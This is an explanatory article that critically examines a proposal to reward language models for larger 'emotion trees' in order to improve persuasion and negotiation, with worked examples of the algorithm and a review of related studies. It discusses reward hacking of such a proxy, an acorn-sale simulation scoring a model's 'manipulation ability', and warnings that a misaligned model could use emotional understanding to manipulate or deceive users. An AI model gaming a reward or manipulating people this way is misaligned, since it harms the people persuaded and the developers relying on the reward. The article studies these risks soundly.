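# Rewarding language models for richer emotion representations: persuasion, negotiation and the risks

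## The proposal, its four assumptions and the background it needs

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can often name the emotion in a piece of text, and researchers have begun to study how they organise these emotions. One method is to draw an emotion tree, a hierarchy of emotion words computed from the probabilities that a model gives them. General words such as "joy" are near the root and specific ones such as "optimism" are further out. Researchers at Harvard University, NTT Research and the University of California, San Diego, developed the method and found that larger models have larger trees. They also suggested that the size of the tree could be used as a reward, the score that guides a model's training, and that this might make models better at persuasion and negotiation.

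Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, measure the size of a tree by its total path length, the sum of the depths of all the words in it. They say that distance measures of this kind are useful for comparing models, and suggest in one sentence that the measures could also be used as a reward, "potentially improving the model's performance in downstream tasks such as persuasion and negotiation". They don't explain how to construct the reward or report any experiments with it.

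Zhao, Okawa and colleagues (2024) first presented this work at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference, as *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Representations in Large Language Models*. The abstract already linked better modelling of emotion to success in simulated negotiations, but did not mention a reward. A longer preprint (Zhao, Okawa and colleagues, 2025) followed on 12 July 2025, and the paper appeared at ICML, another large conference, in Seoul in 2026 as *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*. The ICML abstract recommends theories from psychology as a basis for better *evaluations* of models. Neither that abstract nor the lay summary on the conference's page mentions training.

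The tree reward is an aside in a paper about measurement, so it would be unfair to judge the paper by it. The idea still deserves a close look, because training models to raise a number is tempting once that number is found to be higher in better models, and here the promised benefit is influence over other people.

### Next-word probabilities, rewards and proxies

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Given the text "She checked the lock for the fourth time. The emotion in this sentence is", a model might, to use invented figures, give "anxiety" a probability of 0.4, "fear" 0.3 and "joy" almost 0. To write a reply, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Okawa and colleagues add "The emotion in this sentence is" to each of 5,000 sentences and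 record the probabilities of emotion words from a list of 135, without generating a reply.

The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) until it predicts human-written text well. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that a frustrated customer phrases things differently from a satisfied one, so representing the customer's mood helps a model predict the customer's next words. To that extent, the model learns about emotion as a by-product of learning to predict text.

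Developers then turn the pretrained model into an assistant, and one of their main tools for this is reinforcement learning. The model produces an output $y$, a reward function gives that output a number $R(y)$, and an algorithm changes the parameters $\theta$ so that outputs with high numbers become more probable. The aim is to make the average reward as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\,[R(y)]$$

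$p_\theta$ stands for the model's probabilities and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over outputs drawn from them. In arithmetic, the reward might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, while in haggling it might be the price.

A tree reward would be unusual because it would score the model's probabilities across many sentences, not any text the model had written. It would also be an intrinsic reward, meaning it would be computed from the trained model's own outputs with no outside check, because the tree algorithm never compares the model's emotion words with correct ones.

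It would also be a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers reward in place of what they want, usually because what they want is hard to measure. A proxy can work well until someone tries to raise it directly. A teacher can learn a good deal about how well pupils read from a surprise vocabulary test. If the pupils get the word list a week ahead, and a prize for the best score, the same test mostly shows who memorised the list, because memorising is now the easiest way to do well. Reinforcement learning puts strong pressure on a proxy because it strengthens whatever raises the number, whether or not the developers intended it. When the reward goes up and the thing it stood for does not, researchers call it gaming the reward, or reward hacking.

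### Outputs and activations

A language model turns text into probabilities by computing layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers use the word "representation" both for things they find in the activations and for patterns in the outputs, so the two are easy to confuse.

A model's answer may not reflect all the emotion information in its activations. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, gave a small model the Reddit comment "Btw–I love your flair!", which is labelled "love" in a standard dataset. The model answered "Positive Emotional State". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model failed to detect love, or detected it and then chose a broader term. In the main test, seven models sorted 36,308 such comments into 28 categories. Without the list of labels, they got between 8% and 16% right. With the 28 labels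 in the prompt, the six larger models rose to between 21% and 26%, but the way the comments grouped together in the activations barely changed. The list had mostly helped the models produce an acceptable word. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a concept from the activations, could also recover a good deal of fine-grained emotion information, even though the activations themselves fell most clearly into two groups, roughly positive and negative.

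Emotion trees come from a model's outputs, so a larger tree could reflect a change in how the model processes emotion internally, or only a change in which words it is likely to use.

### Four things "emotion" can mean

Discussions of emotion in language models conflate four things. The first is the model's grasp of emotion concepts, for instance that optimism is a kind of joy. The second is its reading of the emotions of a counterpart, the person or model it is trying to persuade or bargain with, such as whether a customer is annoyed at that moment. The third is the emotion it expresses in its own text. The fourth is whatever it might feel, if it feels anything.

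An experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic shows why the differences matter. They looked in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for emotion vectors, directions that correspond to emotion concepts such as "terrified" or "calm". In one test, a user cheerfully writes that a dose of the painkiller Tylenol has taken all the pain away and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams and changed nothing else, activity along the "terrified" vector rose in the model's later layers. The user still sounded happy, but the situation was dangerous and an appropriate reply would show concern, so the conversation has no single emotion for a model to get right. In dialogues, the team also found separate directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's, at nearly right angles to each other.

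None of this shows that language models have feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues state that their results do not imply subjective experience. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) compared the same findings with what emotions do in people and judged the evidence partial and mixed. They found that the vectors change what the model writes, but without the shifts in attention, decision speed and motivation that mark emotion in biological systems. The emotion tree's developers also write, on the project page of their group, Physics of AI, that their findings do not show that language models feel emotions.

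The tree reward does not require language models to feel emotions. Okawa and colleagues also ran their algorithm on 126 words for wine aromas and got a well-organised tree from Llama 405B, a large Meta model, even though it presumably cannot smell.

The tree depicts a model's grasp of emotion concepts, but the promised benefit depends on reading a counterpart and choosing what to express. To get that benefit, the model must turn its knowledge of how emotion words relate into skill with a particular person, and the proposal does not explain how.

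### The argument laid out

Okawa and colleagues do not present their sentence as an argument, but it takes four assumptions to get from a tree reward to a reason for using one:

1. A larger tree means better understanding of emotion.
2. Training for a larger tree improves that understanding.
3. Better understanding improves persuasion and negotiation.
4. That improvement is worth having.

Assumption 1 holds only if tree size tracks understanding itself, and not some other feature that better models share, such as a wider vocabulary. Okawa and colleagues provide some support, reporting a strong correlation (r = 0.84) between total path length and accuracy at recognising emotions. But they measured it in a single model playing 26 characters, so it compares role-plays, not models. It is also unclear that more structure is always better. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compared eight language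 models with 72 people on 270 emotional scenarios and found that the models already drew sharper boundaries between emotions than the people did. Although sharp boundaries are not the same as large trees, this result makes it less safe to assume that a model with more finely divided emotions understands them in a more human way.

Assumption 2 is about cause, and it has the weakest evidence. All the measurements of tree size come from models that nobody had trained to have large trees. If good understanding produces large trees, the two will go together in such models, but training might still be able to enlarge the tree without adding any understanding. The assumption requires that improving understanding be the easiest way for training to increase tree size, or at least not much harder than the alternatives. Iyer and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt, since a model's emotion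 words shifted a lot while its activations stayed nearly the same, although they had changed the prompt and not the parameters. *Too Categorical to be Human* also compares six training stages of one small model, Olmo 3 7B. The sharp boundaries between emotions were there before post-training started, and different kinds of post-training did not change them. Olmo's developers were not targeting emotion, though, and a reward that did might have more effect.

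Assumption 3 is that a weak grasp of emotion is part of what holds models back in a negotiation, and that a better grasp leads to better moves. Researchers can test this without drawing an emotion tree. In simulated sales conversations, the developers of the emotion tree found that models which predicted the customer's emotions more accurately obtained higher prices. That is encouraging, but understanding the other side may involve several skills. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes small models that negotiated better after learning from worked examples to reason explicitly about the other party. Across the trained versions, success correlated with accuracy at predicting the counterpart's next action, but showed little relation to accuracy at inferring the counterpart's preferences. An emotion tree might therefore not capture the kind of understanding that improves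 negotiation.

Assumption 4 is partly a question of values. Persuasion and negotiation always involve somebody else, and when a model negotiates a higher price, the buyer pays it. For the improvement to be worth having, the gains to the people the model serves would have to outweigh the harm to the people it persuades or negotiates with, including the harm from giving fraudsters the same skill. Okawa and colleagues warn that if a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users would reject, better emotional understanding could help it to "harm, manipulate, or deceive users". A reader who accepts the first three assumptions could therefore oppose the tree reward because they expect it to work.

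### Whether anyone has tried it

As of early December 2026, none of the work that cites the paper seems to include a model trained on a tree reward, and Okawa and colleagues did not train one themselves. They did use reinforcement learning elsewhere in the project, but the reward was a reduction in prediction error rather than the size of a tree. This training helped their model recognise surprise, which it tended to mistake for fear.

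Researchers who cite the work treat it as a finding about how models represent emotion. Iyer and colleagues mention the trees as evidence of hierarchy in outputs and then study activations. *Too Categorical to be Human* counts the trees among broad trends that don't amount to a detailed match with people. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* (2026) and *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) also study the structure of emotion representations, and each cites a version of the work.

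Several projects have come close from the other direction, by using emotion or the state of a counterpart in a reward. They all score the model against something outside itself, which a tree reward would not do. The nearest in form is *EMO-RL* (2025), on recognising emotion in speech. Its reward gives partial credit for near misses, using the psychologist Robert Plutchik's wheel of emotions, on which similar emotions sit side by side and opposites face each other. If the model's answer and the correct label are an angle $\phi$ apart on the wheel, their similarity is

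$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}(\cos\phi + 1)$$

so that a correct answer scores 1, an answer 45 degrees off about 0.85, and the opposite emotion 0. When either emotion is "neutral", the similarity is fixed at one half. There is a structure of emotions in this reward, but it is Plutchik's, the same for every model, and the model cannot increase its score by growing a structure of its own. *AffectGPT-R1* (2025) likewise rewards a model for recognising emotions according to measures based on emotion wheels, with the difference that the model may answer in any words it likes. The reward there includes a penalty for length, to keep the outputs concise.

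Work on bargaining and persuasion has taken its rewards from the conversation. *EmoDistill* (2026) trains negotiators to choose and express emotions, using the negotiation's outcome and a judge's score for each turn. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) computes a reward from a model's next-word probabilities, as a tree reward would, but it uses those of the simulated person being persuaded. The persuader receives a reward when that person's beliefs shift from one turn to the next.

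## How the emotion tree is built and what its size measures

Assumption 1 is that a larger tree means better understanding of emotion. Whether this is true depends on what makes a tree large. The algorithm is short enough to run by hand on three words, and working through it this way shows some properties that are hard to see in a picture of a finished tree.

### From sentences to a matching matrix

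Okawa and colleagues had OpenAI's model GPT-4o write the 5,000 sentences. They asked for emotions "as diverse as possible" and allowed emotion words, so some sentences may just name the feeling. They ran the model under study on each sentence, with the prompt described earlier, and used the 100 most likely of the 135 emotion words. They put the probabilities in a table $Y$ with a row for each sentence and a column for each word, so $Y_{na}$ is the probability of word $a$ after sentence $n$.

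From this table they compute the matching matrix, $C = Y^T Y$, whose entries are

$$C_{ab} = \sum_{n} Y_{na}\,Y_{nb}$$

The entry for two emotion words is the product of their probabilities after each sentence, summed over all the sentences. The entry for "joy" and "optimism" is large if the model tends to give both words a fair amount of probability after the same sentences.

The entry for joy and optimism is the same as the entry for optimism and joy, so the matrix alone can't show which word is the more general. To get a direction, the algorithm divides by row sums. Write $S_a$ for the sum of row $a$. Word $a$ becomes a child of word $b$ if

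$$\frac{C_{ab}}{S_a} > t \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{C_{ab}}{S_a} > \frac{C_{ab}}{S_b}$$

The left inequality requires "joy" to turn up often enough when "optimism" does. The researchers choose the threshold $t$, which is between 0 and 1. The right inequality requires joy to accompany optimism more reliably than optimism accompanies joy, which is supposed to show that joy is the broader of the two.

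These ratios can be read as probabilities. If we pick one of the sentences at random and draw two emotion words for it, each according to the model's probabilities, then $C_{ab}/S_a$ is roughly the chance that the second word is $b$, given that the first was $a$.

Okawa and colleagues assume that the probability of an emotion word coming next equals the model's estimate of how likely that emotion is to fit the sentence. This assumption is convenient but not very safe. Next-word probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so "joy" and "relief" have to share that total even if the sentence describes a soldier's homecoming full of both. Some words are also more common than others, so "happiness" may be more probable than "jubilation" even after a perfect description of jubilation.

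The multiplication also treats the two emotions as independent given the sentence, an assumption the paper doesn't state explicitly. For example, a model might give "gratitude" and "resentment" 0.5 each for "He paid off all my debts without asking me" because the sentence is ambiguous. The matching matrix then counts the two emotions as occurring together, even if hardly anyone in this situation feels both.

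### Three words and four sentences

Here is an invented model with only three emotion words:

| Sentence | Joy | Optimism | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The scan looked better than the doctors had expected." | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| "The children ran shrieking through the sprinkler." | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "She held her newborn son for the first time." | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "The roller coaster tipped over the edge." | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

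The entry for joy and optimism is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.37. The same sum for every pair, including each word with itself, gives the matching matrix:

| | Joy | Optimism | Fear | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 1.71 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 2.30 |
| Optimism | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Fear | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 1.10 |

Joy given optimism is 0.37 / 0.60 = 0.62, and optimism given joy is 0.37 / 2.30 = 0.16. The first exceeds the threshold of 0.3, so optimism becomes a child of joy. Joy given fear is 0.22 / 1.10 = 0.20, which is below the threshold, and no other link reaches it, so fear stands alone. Joy and fear have depth 0 and optimism has depth 1, so the total path length is 1.

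The result depends on the threshold. At 0.15, fear would also become a child of joy, which would make fear a kind of joy and double the total path length to 2 without any change in the model. Comparisons between models therefore have to use the same threshold. Okawa and colleagues do this and find that larger models have larger trees at each threshold they tried.

The tree also depends on the sentences. Suppose GPT-4o had written four more hopeful sentences, and the model gave each of them 0.2 for joy and 0.8 for optimism. The probability of joy given optimism would fall to 0.27 and that of optimism given joy would rise to 0.33, making joy the child of optimism. Most people would say that the two emotions are the wrong way round, but the tree's total path length would still be 1.

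The reason is in the direction condition. $C_{ab}$ appears on both sides of it and cancels, which leaves

$$S_a < S_b$$

When the probabilities in each row of $Y$ add up to 1, as they do here, $S_a$ is the total probability that word $a$ receives across all the sentences. (For joy, 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 2.30.) In a real model the 135 words don't take up all of the next-word probability, so sentences where they take up more of it count for more, but the parent is still the word the model predicts more overall. This is often a reasonable guide to generality, since people use "joy" for a wider range of situations than "optimism". But a word can also become a parent because the author of the sentences favoured that emotion, or because the model tends to predict that word.

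### What counts as large

Links always run from a less predicted word to a more predicted one, so they cannot form a loop. A word can have several parents, however (up to three with a threshold of 0.3), so the result is strictly a directed acyclic graph rather than a tree. Okawa and colleagues use both terms. Their description of the algorithm includes no rule for choosing between parents, and a word's depth can depend on that choice.

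The paper also defines total path length in two ways. The main text adds up the depths of all words, while the appendix adds up only the depths of the leaves, which are words with no children. If "hope" were under "optimism" and "optimism" under the root, "joy", the main text's definition would give 1 + 2 = 3 and the appendix's would give 2. Average depth, the other measure reported, is the mean distance from the root to the leaves. Anyone using tree size as a reward would have to choose a definition first, because training would respond to whichever version the code computed.

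Under either definition, a tree can be large because it contains many words or because it has many levels. Okawa and colleagues interpret the number of words as the model's emotional vocabulary, and the depth as its sophistication in grouping related emotions. Total path length combines the two and gives extra weight to long chains. One parent with three children scores 3, while the same four words in a single chain score 6, whether or not the chain makes sense.

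A model that understood emotions perfectly, and gave the correct word a probability of 1 after every sentence, would have no tree at all. No two words would ever both receive probability after the same sentence, so every entry linking two different words would be 0. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 135 words, whatever the sentence, would have no tree either. A hierarchy with several levels needs a model that divides its probability among several words in a way that depends on the sentence's meaning.

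This helps explain why trees grow in real models. A weak model spreads its probability in ways that have little to do with the sentence, while a better one spreads it over related words. Models trained on human text are also unlikely to become completely certain of one word, since people describe the same feeling with different words and accurate predictions have to reflect that. Among existing models, then, larger trees may well go with better understanding, but the measure doesn't guarantee this. A model could improve while its tree shrank, and with different probabilities, even the three words above can form a larger tree while the model names the right emotion less often.

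### The psychology behind the tree

The idea that emotions form a hierarchy comes from psychology. In 1987 Phillip Shaver and colleagues had people sort emotion words by similarity and found a handful of basic emotions (love, joy, anger, sadness, fear and perhaps surprise) with more specific ones beneath them. Okawa and colleagues take their 135 words and their emotion wheel, a circular drawing of the hierarchy, from this study. Only the grouping of the words matters on this wheel, whereas position on the circle matters on Plutchik's wheel, which the EMO-RL reward is based on.

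Shaver's hierarchy came from judgements of similarity, but the emotion tree also needs an asymmetry in which optimism is a kind of joy and joy is not a kind of optimism. Storm, Storm and Ratchford (1988) tested whether people see this kind of asymmetry in *Breadth of Meaning, Informativeness, and Superordination Relationships Among Selected Emotion Terms*. They chose ten pairs in which one word ought to be a kind of the other, such as terror and fear, and asked 60 students to choose the more sensible of two statements, for instance "joy is a form of happiness" or "happiness is a form of joy". The students leaned the expected way on almost all the pairs, but only four of the preferences were statistically significant, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming the asymmetry.

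However, the students also had a significant preference in 11 of 30 further pairs, added for comparison, in which neither word was supposed to be a kind of the other. They even seemed to prefer calling sadness a form of happiness to the reverse. Storm and colleagues suggested that the hierarchy might need more levels, or that emotion words might not form a hierarchy at all and the students, forced to choose, had used some other criterion.

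The direction condition has the same weakness, because it finds a direction for any two words with unequal row sums, whether or not they are related. In the worked example, fear and joy satisfy the condition, and only the threshold prevents fear from being classified as a kind of joy.

Okawa and colleagues connect their trees to another idea from psychology, emotional granularity, also called emotion differentiation. *Emotion Differentiation and Youth Mental Health* (2021) defines it as "how specifically people identify their emotional experiences". Children start with broad categories and refine them with age. Okawa and colleagues see a parallel in the more detailed trees of larger models, which they write "may suggest" a growing capacity for emotional processing. The parallel is loose, because Llama 8B does not develop into Llama 405B, and the research on children and adults is about how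 people distinguish their own feelings, not how they label somebody else's.

What gets measured also differs. In *Feelings or Words?* (Barrett, 2004), 53 students rated their current feelings on 88 emotion adjectives, three times a day for 60 days. In studies like this, some people's ratings of sadness, anxiety and anger rise and fall together, as if the words all meant "bad". Others, who have high granularity, report sadness on one occasion and anger on another. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (2026) gives the example of somebody who is angry at missing a promotion, afraid after bad news about their health and sad after negative feedback. A less granular person would report similar levels of all three each time. Researchers usually score granularity, as *Executive Functions and Emotional Granularity* (2025) does, by computing how closely a person's ratings of different emotions agree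 across occasions, separately for pleasant and unpleasant emotions. They then reverse the scale, so that closer agreement gives a lower granularity score.

The emotion tree, by contrast, is built from overlap, since it links two words only if the model predicts both after the same sentences. This isn't quite a contradiction, because the tree relies on lopsided overlap between a general and a specific word, while granularity research looks at whether words of the same kind rise and fall together. Still, a large tree is not evidence of high granularity in the psychologists' sense. To show a connection, someone would have to compute the standard granularity index on the model's probabilities and compare it with the tree.

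Barrett mainly asked whether such ratings reflect people's feelings or only their understanding of the words. To separate the two, Barrett also had the students judge how similar emotion words were in meaning. Barrett found some evidence that word meanings influenced the ratings, but the data were also consistent with feelings driving the ratings. Researchers who give a language model a single prompt have only the words to work with.

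### Rival theories of emotion

Not all psychologists think a hierarchy best describes emotions. Dimensional theories place them in a continuous space, usually with one axis for valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and another for arousal (how activated the person is). Terror and rage are both unpleasant and high in arousal, while boredom is unpleasant but low in arousal. In the version Barrett describes, reports of emotion form a circle in which neighbours such as happy and satisfied are similar, emotions a quarter-turn apart are unrelated, and those on opposite sides are opposites.

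Okawa and colleagues list the absence of valence and arousal among the limitations of their method. Some of this information probably enters the tree indirectly, since a model rarely predicts "joy" and "grief" after the same sentence. But if anger, fear and contentment head three separate families, the tree can't represent that anger is closer to fear than to contentment. That could be a serious omission in a negotiation, where knowing whether the other side is calm or agitated may be more useful than knowing whether "irritation" or "annoyance" is the better word. A tree is compatible in principle with valence and arousal, since words can have positions in a space and also form groups, but a measure based only on the groups will miss some of what a model represents.

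Constructionist theories raise a more basic problem, because they hold that each person constructs emotions from experience, context and learned concepts, rather than detecting fixed categories in themselves. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* notes that such theories predict considerable differences between people, who may feel different emotions in response to the same event. If that is right, there is no single correct tree for a model to match, and a scenario may have no single correct label. Researchers could still ask whether a model's tree resembles the one most English speakers would produce, but that is a more modest question about shared language.

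### Larger models, larger trees

The main evidence for assumption 1 is that the trees grow with model size. GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, has no meaningful tree. In Meta's Llama 3.1, both total path length and average depth increase from the 8-billion-parameter version to the 70-billion and again to the 405-billion. This fits assumption 1, since larger Llama models are better at most things. But a comparison of four models, three from the same family, can't show whether the growth reflects understanding, vocabulary or something else that improves with scale.

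Growth by itself also doesn't show that the trees are any good, since, as the example with joy and optimism showed, a tree can be upside down and keep its size. For that, Okawa and colleagues compared the Llama trees with Shaver's wheel. In one test they cut each tree into clusters, gave two emotions a distance of 0 if they were in the same cluster and 1 otherwise, and correlated these distances with the gap between the emotions' colours on the wheel. In another they counted the average number of steps from one emotion to the other in the tree. The cluster results changed between the 2025 preprint and the 2026 conference version:

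| Correlation with the human wheel | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, 2025 preprint | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Clusters, 2026 version | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Steps between words | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

These correlations are all well above zero, and the trees clearly reproduce a good part of the human grouping, which is impressive for a method that doesn't use the wheel. The significance levels (p < 0.001 throughout) are weaker evidence than they seem, because 135 words make 9,045 pairs, and with that many pairs even a weak correlation would be significant.

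Assumption 1 depends on how the agreement changes as the tree grows. In every row, agreement peaks at 70B and then falls, while the tree keeps growing. The two versions differ on whether the smallest or the largest Llama's clusters are more human-like. According to the lay summary on the conference's page, the trees of larger models "increasingly resemble" those in human psychology. That is true from 8B to 70B (only slightly for the step counts), but not from 70B to 405B.

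From 70B to 405B, the tree grew, but its match with the emotion wheel, the only check on its quality, got worse. The wheel has only a few levels, so the deeper tree may contain finer distinctions that the wheel leaves out. Okawa and colleagues suggest that such deeper hierarchies might even be useful to psychologists. But the extra branches of the 405B tree could also be less sensible. Finding out would require asking people whether the new parent-child pairs are right.

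To check whether their results depend on one dataset, model or phrase, Okawa and colleagues also used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with human labels, along with variants of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and other wordings of the prompt. The GoEmotions test is especially useful because GPT-4o wrote all the text in the main experiments. If GPT-4o's examples of surprise are too narrow, for instance, a model could score badly on surprise because it represents the emotion more accurately.

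### One model playing 26 people

Okawa and colleagues directly compared tree size with skill at recognising emotions only in a second experiment. GPT-4o wrote 20 scenarios for each of the 135 emotion words, 2,700 in total, and was told not to use the word itself. Llama 405B then had to name the emotion in each scenario. It chose the exact word 15.2% of the time, and a word from the correct one of the six broad groups 87.1% of the time.

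The many near-synonyms among the 135 words help explain the gap between these numbers. Hupka, Lenton and Hutchison (1999), in *Universal Development of Emotion Categories in Natural Language*, note that Shaver's words fall into 25 categories of synonyms. A model that always found the right category and then picked a word from it at random would be exactly right 25 times in 135, or 18.5%, while guessing at random among all the words would be right 0.7% of the time. So 15.2% is compatible with a rather good grasp of the scenarios. The 87.1% is also solid, since always answering with a sadness word, the largest group, would score 27%. These figures don't show how well the model makes intermediate distinctions, such as between disappointment and shame, which a larger tree is supposed to reflect.

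Okawa and colleagues then had the model answer as different people by adding phrases such as "As a low-income person, I think the emotion involved in this situation is". The 26 personas varied in gender, ethnicity, religion, age, income, education, health and disability. They computed an accuracy and a tree for each persona. The 0.84 correlation between accuracy and total path length comes from these 26 pairs. The correlation between accuracy and average depth was only 0.48.

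The higher figure is the best available evidence for assumption 1. It suggests that, for one model on one set of scenarios, the size of the tree is a fair guide to the quality of the answers and can be measured without labels. Total path length depends on both the number of words in the tree and their depth. If depth alone is only moderately related to accuracy, as the lower figure suggests, then a good part of the 0.84 probably comes from the number of words, and vocabulary would matter more than hierarchy.

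But the personas are an odd way to vary understanding, since Llama 405B has the same parameters, and so the same knowledge of emotions, in all 26 roles. The project page of Physics of AI reports that the tree shrinks markedly when the model answers as an autistic person, which it says agrees with findings in psychology. The smaller tree reflects the model's imitation of what its training data suggest about autistic people, rather than a decline in its own understanding of emotion.

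The trees are very sensitive to phrases that describe a persona. Raising the persona's age from 10 to 70 changed 798 of the 2,700 answers and 69 links, in trees that mostly have about 100 links. Switching the persona from able-bodied to physically disabled changed 744 answers and 43 links. A measure of what a model knows about emotion should not change this much when only the persona changes.

The correlation also has a simpler explanation. The accuracy and the tree come from the same model's answers to the same scenarios, so anything that distorts the answers can affect both. When the model answered as a physically disabled person, it mislabelled 26.5% of all emotions as "frustration". Overusing one label produces many wrong answers and also leaves less variety from which to build a tree. This persona has the simplest tree and the lowest accuracy of the four that Okawa and colleagues show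 side by side. A few stereotyped personas like this could produce a strong correlation among 26 points even if tree size doesn't track understanding more generally.

The persona study did not run either of two better tests. The first would be to measure tree size and recognition accuracy in many separately trained models of similar size, all under the same neutral prompt, and see whether the two still correlate. The second, which would be better still, would be to train models to have larger trees and then test their recognition. This would also bear on assumption 2.

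### Who gets misread

The persona experiment tested for bias and found a good deal of it. The model was more accurate when it answered as a man, a White person, a rich person or a highly educated person than as a woman, a Black person, a poor person or a less educated person. The gaps grew when a persona combined disadvantages, and of the combinations tested, accuracy was lowest when the model answered as a low-income Black woman. The mistakes followed stereotypes. The model tended to mislabel anger, fear and sadness as shame when it answered as an Asian person, and as guilt when it answered as a Hindu. It often labelled sad scenarios as anger when it answered as a Black person, and it mistook other emotions for fear when it answered as a poor woman.

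"Accuracy" here means agreement with the word GPT-4o started from. A constructionist would point out that a 70-year-old who sees loneliness where GPT-4o intended sadness isn't necessarily wrong. The prompt tests how the model expects a woman to label a situation rather than how well it reads a woman's emotions, although the project page describes the result as if it measured both. Both abilities could matter in a negotiation, but a seller needs to read the buyer's emotions more than to predict how the buyer would label a paragraph about someone else.

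To see whether real people differ in the same ways, Okawa and colleagues gave one scenario for each of the 135 words to 60 online participants, who chose among the six broad emotions. Some patterns matched, with female participants and the female persona both tending to mistake anger for fear, and Black participants and the Black persona both mistaking fear for anger. Overall, though, women were more accurate than men among the participants, while the model was less accurate with the female persona than with the male one. Dividing 60 people by gender, race and education leaves small groups, so these comparisons are suggestive at best.

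The biases are a problem for assumption 1, whatever their source, because total path length is a single number for a whole model under a single prompt. Two models could have trees of the same size under the neutral prompt even if one of them turned a quarter of all emotions into frustration when a user mentioned a disability. A developer who selected models by tree size would not see this difference and would have no reason to look for it.

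### How internal is the tree?

Okawa and colleagues describe larger trees as a sign of richer "internal emotion organization", though "internal" is a loose word for a tree computed from outputs. They also examined the internal representations of the 135 emotions in GPT-2 and the three Llama models, using hierarchical clustering, a standard method for grouping similar items step by step. The larger models again had deeper hierarchies, but the groups were unlike those in the psychological theories.

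They count this in favour of the emotion tree, which they consider a more accurate way to evaluate what models understand. It could equally count against the tree, because if the human-looking groups appear in the outputs and not in the representations that produce them, the tree may mostly reflect that the model has learned to use emotion words the way people do. The clustering result doesn't settle the question, since a different measure of similarity between representations might have found more familiar groups.

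Other work on activations has found structure that resembles the dimensional theories of emotion more than Shaver's. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2026) used singular value decomposition, a technique for finding the few directions along which data vary most, on a model's activations for sentences rewritten to express different emotions. The emotions occupied a space with few dimensions, some of them easy to interpret, and the structure carried over to eight datasets in five languages. Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors are also directions in a space. A model could store emotions in such a space and still produce a tree when asked for a word, just as people who see a continuous range of colours call scarlet a kind of red.

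## Whether reading emotions well makes a better persuader or negotiator

Even if training could produce a larger tree, and a larger tree reflected a better understanding of emotion, a developer who wanted a better negotiator would still need assumption 3, that better understanding leads to better results. The 0.84 correlation from the persona experiment does not support this assumption, because the model only labelled written scenarios and did not bargain with anyone. The emotion tree's developers did run one bargaining experiment, in which a language model tried to sell an acorn.

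### The acorn sale

The Physics of AI project page describes a simulation in which language models play a customer and a salesperson who is selling an acorn. At each turn, the customer model reports its emotions and the salesperson model predicts them. The group scored the predictions against the self-reports and measured "manipulation ability" by the acorn's final price.

In the group's example of a success, GPT-4o emphasized the acorn's rarity, mentioning its "lineage of renowned oaks", and offered a satisfaction guarantee. It predicted the customer's emotions correctly, the customer reported feelings such as love and joy, and the acorn sold for $50. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, mistook the customer's surprise for anger from the start. It replied politely, but the customer's mood did not improve and the acorn sold for $1.

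Two conversations are too few to show a pattern. Physics of AI concludes that better prediction "enhances manipulation potential", but it gives no figure for the overall link between accurate predictions and higher prices. Even a correlation couldn't support that conclusion, because it is a claim about cause.

The experiment's result was a main finding of the 2024 workshop paper by Zhao and colleagues. The 2025 preprint mentions the experiment only as "Experiment 5", and the 2026 conference version leaves it out, apart from a passing reference to "emotion dynamics in conversation" in the review of earlier research. The omission doesn't mean the experiment was wrong. But the conference version still proposes the tree reward, and it no longer reports any experiment in which models that understood emotion better also persuaded or negotiated better.

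The set-up has weaknesses too. The customer's "emotions" are words that a language model wrote about itself. If the same model or a closely related one played the seller, it could predict those words because it would have written similar ones, and this would not help it with a human customer. The seller also influences the emotions it is trying to predict. A customer who is enjoying a pitch may be easier to read than one who is backing away, so accurate predictions could be a result of a sale going well rather than its cause.

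### Emotional skill or general ability

GPT-4o is better than GPT-4o-mini at most things, so it could be better at both predicting emotions and haggling without the first skill contributing to the second. Training a model to predict emotions therefore might not make it better at haggling.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the seller model the same and changing only the information it receives about the customer's emotions. Before each reply, one group of sellers would receive the customer's actual self-report, another would receive a report from a different conversation, and a third would receive nothing. The mismatched reports are needed because any text about emotions might prompt the seller to write more warmly. Suppose the average price is $10 without a report. If it rises to $18 with true reports and stays near $10 with mismatched ones, then accurate information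 about the customer's emotions helps the seller get a higher price. If it stays near $10 in all three groups, then poor emotion reading was not keeping the price low.

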